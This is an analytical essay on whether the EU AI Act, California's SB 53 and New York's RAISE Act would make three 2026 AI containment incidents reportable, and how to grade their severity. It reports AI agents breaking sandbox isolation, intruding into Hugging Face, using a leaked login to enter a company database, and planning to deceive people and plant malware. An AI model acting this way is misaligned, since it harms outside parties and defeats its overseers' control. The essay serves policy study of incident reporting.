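The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its results: a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Deception and loss of control are not part of the definition, and near misses do not count.

The Act has two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those used in medicine or hiring. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class that includes the most capable models. Article 55 is more relevant to the incidents of 2026. It has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later.

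A voluntary code of practice explains how developers of these models can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused. The code covers incidents throughout a model's life and sets a separate deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach related to the model, including a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights elsewhere. A containment incident fits that category more easily than it fits the Act's list of harms. However, the Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A company could argue that it never meant its sandbox test to take place in real-world conditions, and a regulator could reply that the test did so once the agent reached a real company.

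| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Depends on the start date of the high-risk rules, which the Commission proposed in 2025 to postpone | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
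| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time. Anthropic did not find its January incident until months later. New York's 72 hours also start once the developer learns enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. This could matter when some employees know about a crossing and others do not, as at OpenAI in May and June.

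### Three incidents on the same scales

The ratings below are judgements, except for the California official's statement about Hugging Face. The ratings in the row for failed safeguards use the defence-in-depth levels from INES and assume that an uncontrolled hacking agent could do very serious harm. A rater who thinks the worst case was modest would have to lower all three.

| Scale or law | Hugging Face intrusion | Anthropic's package-publishing incident | AI Security Institute's incident |
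|---|---|---|---|
| Harm done (MIT FutureTech, 1 to 5) | 2: a few users' credentials, private code, and probably more than $10,000 in response costs | 1 or 2: depends on what was in the company's database | 1: the institute found no real-world harm |
| Failed safeguards (by analogy with INES, 0 to 3) | 3: isolation failed, staff dismissed an alert, and the victim had to stop the attack | 3: the network was open, and nobody noticed until a later search | 2: no live monitoring, but the security team noticed after three days |
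| California, SB 53 | Not reportable, according to the state; deception is arguable | Probably not: no injury and no known deception of Anthropic | Probably not: the agent deceived outsiders, not its developer |
| New York, RAISE Act | Not in force; same definition | Not in force; same definition | Not in force; same definition |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Arguable as a serious cybersecurity breach | Arguable, but weaker | Probably not: the attack failed |

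The three incidents rank nearly the same on the harm scale. On failed safeguards, the package incident ranks as high as the Hugging Face intrusion because a missing safeguard counts as much as a broken one, even though the agents at OpenAI had to break through a barrier and the Anthropic model did not. Ranking the incidents by the models' abilities would require another scale.

The institute's incident scores lowest on every measure, which seems wrong given how carefully the agent planned to mislead people. The US deception category covers only techniques aimed at the developer, so it excludes deception of a stranger, however elaborate, and may exclude deception of an outside tester. The company that trained the model must report incidents, but it may learn of one involving an outside tester only if the tester tells it.

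### Whether to grade harm that did not happen

OpenAI called the Hugging Face intrusion a "warning shot", which describes what the incident revealed rather than how much damage it did. Arnold and Llerena want reporting rules to focus on what incidents reveal, too. They would make an incident reportable if it was unexpected, if it indicated advanced ability in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking, or if it exposed failures of safety and security. Their main objection to the present laws is that they require a report only when a model was deceptive and risk has increased, and a developer may not know either until after an investigation.

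Whitford (2026), in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, describes the problem for lawmakers as serious incidents in testing and training that pose no imminent catastrophic risk. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) predicts that such incidents will become more frequent and more consequential. If that is right, a severity scale based on deaths will register little of this increase until many people have died.

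The first argument for grading severity only by actual harm is that claims about potential harm can't be verified. To judge that an incident "could have been" catastrophic, a rater has to imagine a series of further steps and give each a probability. Two honest raters can disagree completely, and no later discovery will prove either wrong. Nearly every blocked login could also have led to something worse, so a count that includes potential harm can grow without limit. Sidhu and colleagues warn that large numbers of alerts already heavily burden the people who review them.

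Companies may also benefit from a high severity rating. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) cites the journalist Pranav Dixit, who observed that OpenAI can present its unreleased models as frighteningly good at hacking and then take credit for slowing down. A developer worried about lawsuits has an incentive to prefer a low rating. In both cases, the company with the most information has an interest in the rating.

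The best reply to the verification objection is that some statements about potential harm are quite easy to check. Under INES, raters count safeguards, and records show whether a monitor was running. Arnold and Llerena repeat similarly concrete questions from the researcher Stephen Casper: how hard the sandbox was to escape, what the prompt encouraged, how the models differed from released ones, and how much effort it took to stop them. Reruns can add quantitative evidence, which can lower severity ratings as well as raise them. For example, OpenAI found that its models attacked outside infrastructure far less often in a commercial set-up, which is a reason to lower an estimate of the danger to ordinary users.

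Defenders of harm-based scales can answer that INES works because nuclear plants have documented safeguards, a worst case that engineers can calculate, and inspectors who can enter the site. AI developers have none of these to the same degree. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, although mature high-risk industries do. Until outsiders can see the list of safeguards, a defence-in-depth rating would mostly repeat the developer's own account. For public databases, which work from news reports, the defenders of harm-based scales seem to have the stronger argument. Their argument is weaker for regulators and embedded investigators, who could ask for the records.

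Much of the disagreement comes from using one threshold to decide both whether the government should hear about an event and how bad it was. A short report takes little work, and Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could file most reports periodically, with identifying details removed. The threshold for reporting can therefore be low, while severity scores can still count only documented harm. Wei and Heim also discuss voluntary channels alongside mandatory thresholds, and the voluntary channels could take reports of near misses that no law covers.

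A record could then have one score for harm, another for failed safeguards, and a written description of what the incident revealed, with the evidence attached. The MIT AI Risk Initiative already does something similar for national security, rating five kinds of impact and separately classifying each threat by novelty, imminence and autonomy. Adding the two scores would bring back the problem in the CISA example, where the result depends on how much weight someone gives to the imagined part.

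Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, describes a September order in which Governor Newsom asked officials how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable in California. The resulting recommendations, announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), include expanded incident reporting and an emergency power to shut models down, but they are not yet law.

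OpenAI has suggested more specific wording that would cover models in training or evaluation, and include conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face intrusion would clearly qualify, and the package incident probably would too, since the model used a leaked login to enter a company's database. The institute's incident, in which the agent tried to plant malware in a public project, is less certain. It would depend on whether the malware could have exposed anyone's confidential data if the maintainer had accepted it.
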